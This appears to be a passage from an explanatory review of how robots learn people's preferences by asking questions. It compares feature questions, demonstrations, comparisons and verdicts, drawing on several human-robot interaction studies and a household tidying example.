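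The language model's guess could still save questions if the robot used it as a starting point. Suppose the model gives the fragile rule a probability of 70% and each of the others 10%, and the householder's answers are reliable. The robot asks about the clear glass tumbler first, then the blue bucket and the grey box if necessary. It needs 1.5 questions on average, compared with 2 when all the rules start equally likely. If the guess is wrong, it needs up to 3.

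### A robot that names the feature it is unsure about

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied a robot that asks questions. A person guides the robot's arm to teach it to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so her paths pass a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't paying attention to it.

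The researchers write the probability of a demonstration *τ* as

P(*τ*) ∝ exp(Σ *βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ*(*τ*)),

where *φᵢ* is the value of feature *i*, such as distance from the laptop, *θᵢ* is how much the person cares about it, and *βᵢ* is how much attention she paid to it while demonstrating. If *βᵢ* is zero, every value of *θᵢ* makes the demonstration equally likely, so the robot learns nothing about how much she cares.

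Their method, ASQ, looks for neglected features by how much they vary. Someone who is trying to keep away from a laptop will do so fairly consistently, so a wide spread of distances suggests that she wasn't trying. The robot proceeds as follows:

1. It measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations.
2. It compares this variation with that of simulated demonstrators, some of whom attend to the feature and some of whom ignore it.
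3. It calculates the probability of each possible set of neglected features and picks the most probable set.
4. It tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that focus on them.
5. It learns the reward from all the demonstrations, giving each feature more weight in those where the person was probably attending to it.

A language model first removes features that people are unlikely to care about, such as the distance to a fork. If the robot starts with equal probabilities that the person ignored the laptop or attended to it, and the observed spread is five times as likely when people ignore it, the robot then assigns an 83% probability that the person ignored it.

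In this study, only the robot gives explanations. The person answers by moving the robot's arm, so the study doesn't test whether a robot can learn from people's explanations.

In simulation, the robot received ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, followed by up to five more. Asking about the features ASQ picked recovered the reward faster than asking about random ones, although the advantage varied with the features. When the neglected feature was height above the table, the robot already did well, because otherwise good paths tended to stay low.

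ASQ would miss the tidying robot's problem, though. Suppose the householder demonstrates how to tidy and always keeps the robot well away from the guest's blue glass vase on the high shelf. The robot's distances to fragile things, blue things, things on high shelves and the guest's things are then identical and consistently large. A robot using ASQ would infer that she had attended to all four features and would ask about none. The method assumes that features vary independently once the person's attention is known, but Merker and colleagues acknowledge that real features are often correlated.

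### Twelve people and a mug of coffee

Merker and colleagues then had 12 people teach a physical robot arm. They told everyone that four things mattered: keeping the mug upright, staying close to the table, staying away from electronics, and staying away from people. Each participant taught the robot under three conditions, in varying order, and in each condition gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features.

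| What the robot did | Average change in reward | Workload score | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only asked for a demonstration | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 people |
| Performed the task, then asked | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 people |
| Named the neglected feature, then asked | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 people |

The reward improved only when the robot named the feature. The difference from each of the other conditions was statistically significant (p < 0.001) but small, about 4% of the range between the worst and best test trajectories. The differences in workload and preference could be due to chance.

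Most of the improvement came from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. When the robot had named a feature, it could assume that people were attending to that feature and weight their demonstrations accordingly. Without this weighting, the reward fell by 0.017 in that condition too. Applying the weighting in all three conditions left no significant differences between them. Naming the feature did change what people attended to. They reported overwhelmingly emphasising the named feature, whereas people who had watched the robot perform the task often misidentified what it had got wrong.

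Some people also misunderstood the request. When people were told that the robot was unsure about distance to the laptop, some showed it a safe working distance and others moved the mug as far away as they could. A householder asked about "fragile things" might likewise think of wine glasses or of anything that could break.

The robot always named the right feature because the researchers chose it and had told participants to care about all four features. The study therefore doesn't show what happens when the robot asks about something the person doesn't mind. It also doesn't measure how many questions ASQ saves, since every condition used the same number of demonstrations.

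### What each kind of question reveals

If the householder answers reliably, the tidying robot can separate its four rules with the following numbers of questions.

| Question | What the answer reveals | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| "May I move your glass jug?" | Whether one change is acceptable | 2 |
| "Which is worse, moving the glass tumbler or the blue bucket?" | Which of two changes she minds more | 1.5 on average if she may answer "about the same", otherwise 2 |
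| "Does it matter whether a thing is fragile?" | Whether one feature counts | 2.25 on average, at most 3 |
| "Which of these four features bothered you?" | Which feature counts most | 1 |
| "Why did you object?" | Possibly the whole rule | 1, if the robot understands the answer |

When a robot learning side-effect penalties asks a person to choose between two outcomes, it learns which side effect she considers worse but not whether it may cause either of them. If she says that moving the tumbler is worse, she may still object to moving the bucket.

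Questions about features look better when the robot doesn't assume that one of its four rules is true. The householder described earlier objects only to moving things that are both fragile and the guest's. Her rule is one of the 16,384 that fit the record, and finding it by verdicts alone can take 14 questions. If the robot instead asks whether each feature matters, she says yes to fragility and ownership, and no to colour and height. Her rule must then cover either things that are fragile *and* the guest's or things that are fragile *or* the guest's. A question about her own glass jug decides between these two, so the robot needs five questions instead of 14.

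This saving depends on most features being irrelevant. Nearly all of the 16,384 rules involve all four features, so if she said yes to every question, the robot would rule out very few rules.

Only a free explanation, among the answers in the table, can mention a feature the robot has never considered. It is also the hardest to evaluate, because none of the human studies here measured how accurately a robot learns from one.

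### Feature questions from people and to people

People seem to prefer feature questions when they are learning. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) showed 12 people two videos of each of four tasks, such as stacking coloured shapes to make a "sandwich", and let them ask questions before trying the task themselves. Each person asked roughly 41 questions. Of these, 82% were about features ("Does the way in which I grasp this matter?"), 14% asked whether an action was right and 4% asked for a demonstration. Participants also tended to point at objects, hold them up or act out what they meant.

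In a second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot to pour cereal, add salt and pour a drink. The robot asked two scripted questions about each skill.

| Type of question | Time to ask | Time to answer | Rated smartest by | Rated easiest by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on a movement | 14.1 s | 3.3 s | 3 people | 10 people |
| Request for a demonstration | 7.4 s | 24.1 s | 2 people | 3 people |
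| Question about a feature | 9.6 s | 7.2 s | 13 people | 5 people |

The average time to answer a feature question drops to 4.1 seconds without the people who didn't understand the question at first. Counting both asking and answering, a feature question took about as long as a verdict, because the robot had to act out a whole movement before anyone could give a verdict on it. A household robot that showed a photograph instead would save much of that time. The ratings for ease didn't differ significantly, and each type of question was always paired with the same skill, so some of the differences may come from the skills.

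Cakmak and Thomaz didn't measure how often people answered wrongly, but their participants' comments suggest that a plain yes or no can mislead. One participant approved a way of pouring cereal and later explained that it would only work with a full box. Another said no and volunteered that the cereal would spill, a side effect that the no alone would not have identified.

In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), Basu, Singhal and Dragan showed people two ways for a car to drive, asked which they preferred, and then asked which feature was most responsible for the preference. They assumed that people are more likely to name a feature if they care about it a lot and the two drives differ in it a lot.

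Ten people answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 comparisons with an extra feature question. They then compared drives based on the two learned rewards in ten new situations, and 74% of the time they chose the drive based on the reward learned with feature questions. Each comparison with a feature question asks for two answers, so the method doesn't strictly save questions. But people didn't seem to mind the extra question, and rated its usefulness at 5.8 out of 7.

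Basu and colleagues also let people answer "I don't know" to the feature question. This helped in a simulation with one true reward, because people skipped questions they would otherwise have answered almost at random. The system did much worse when it tried to predict which questions people would skip and chose its questions accordingly. The researchers suspect that their selection rule, volume removal, caused this.

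### Demonstrations and comparisons on the same budget

Verdicts are quick to give, but a demonstration contains more information. Larian and colleagues measured how much by simulating a person who never makes mistakes in a small gridworld with two features. They drew between 1 and 20 random pieces of feedback, all of one type, and calculated what share of possible reward weights still fitted that feedback.

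Demonstrations left the smallest share of possibilities at every budget, and even one ruled out most of them. At each step, a demonstration implies that the chosen action was at least as good as every alternative, while a comparison rules out only one ordering of two trajectories. Comparisons came close to demonstrations only at budgets of 15 or more. Corrections and emergency stops levelled off with a much larger share remaining.

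Larian and colleagues prove that with unlimited feedback, comparisons instead narrow the reward more than any other type, unless the environment makes all the types equivalent. A demonstration shows only what is best. If the householder guides the robot around both a vase and a lamp, the robot never learns which she would rather lose when it can't avoid both, and a comparison can settle that. The paper describes comparisons as overtaking demonstrations when the budget grows, but this happens only in the theory, not at any budget they measured.

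Counting each demonstration as one query also overstates the advantage of demonstrations. In Cakmak and Thomaz's experiment, people took about seven times as long to give a demonstration as to give a verdict. If the householder's time is the limit, the advantage could shrink or disappear.

When Larian and colleagues spread feedback at random over different grid layouts with lava, emergency stops led to better behaviour in new layouts than comparisons did. The simulated person stopped the agent just before it entered the lava, so each stop showed where the danger was. A householder who objects when she sees the robot reaching for a vase also shows where the problem is, but her objection doesn't reveal which feature of the vase she was worried about.

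### The difficulty of unusual cases

People may judge disagreement states less reliably than ordinary ones, because their mix of features is unfamiliar. None of these human studies compared error rates on familiar and unfamiliar cases, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

The existing evidence is indirect. Cakmak and Thomaz deliberately included some unusual cases, such as pouring cereal from a direction that people rarely demonstrated because the robot's arm was hard to move there. People still answered the cereal questions in 3.3 seconds on average. That doesn't suggest much difficulty, but a quick answer can be wrong, and the average includes a more ordinary question.

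A pilot study by Basu and colleagues suggests that the way a robot builds its questions can greatly affect how consistently people's choices match their preferences. For two drives whose rewards differed by 0.5, estimates from a few participants imply that people picked the better one 69% of the time with plain comparisons and 94% with richer questions. The richer questions used pairs of drives that differed in only a few features, which may have made them easier to compare. Thinking about features may also have helped, as most participants believed it did. A household robot could similarly show the same vase in two colours rather than a vase beside a suitcase.

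Even if people judge disagreement states badly, random questions are no better, since only those that land on such states help, and the householder is just as likely to misjudge them. Suppose she errs on these states 30% of the time instead of 10%. The robot then needs about 30 chosen questions to reach the same confidence in its rule that 5 gave it at the lower error rate. The rules disagree in only 4% of events, so getting 30 useful answers from random questions would take more than 700 of them.

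If a person makes the same mistake every time, more context might help, but repeating the question wouldn't. *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration* cites work on making people's answers more accurate by adding context to a robot's questions, or by having the robot say how uncertain it is. It also warns that people dislike a robot that asks constantly. Cakmak and Thomaz report that teachers sometimes ignore questions they think are bad. A question about an odd scene may well seem bad unless the robot explains why it is asking.

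Asking about a feature avoids the odd scene, but people don't always know what they care about in the abstract. In an earlier study that Basu and colleagues describe, people thought they wanted a self-driving car to drive as they did, but they preferred a more cautious one. The robot could therefore ask the householder both whether it may move the jug and whether fragility matters to her. If she allows it to move the jug but says she worries about breakages, it should ask again before touching it.
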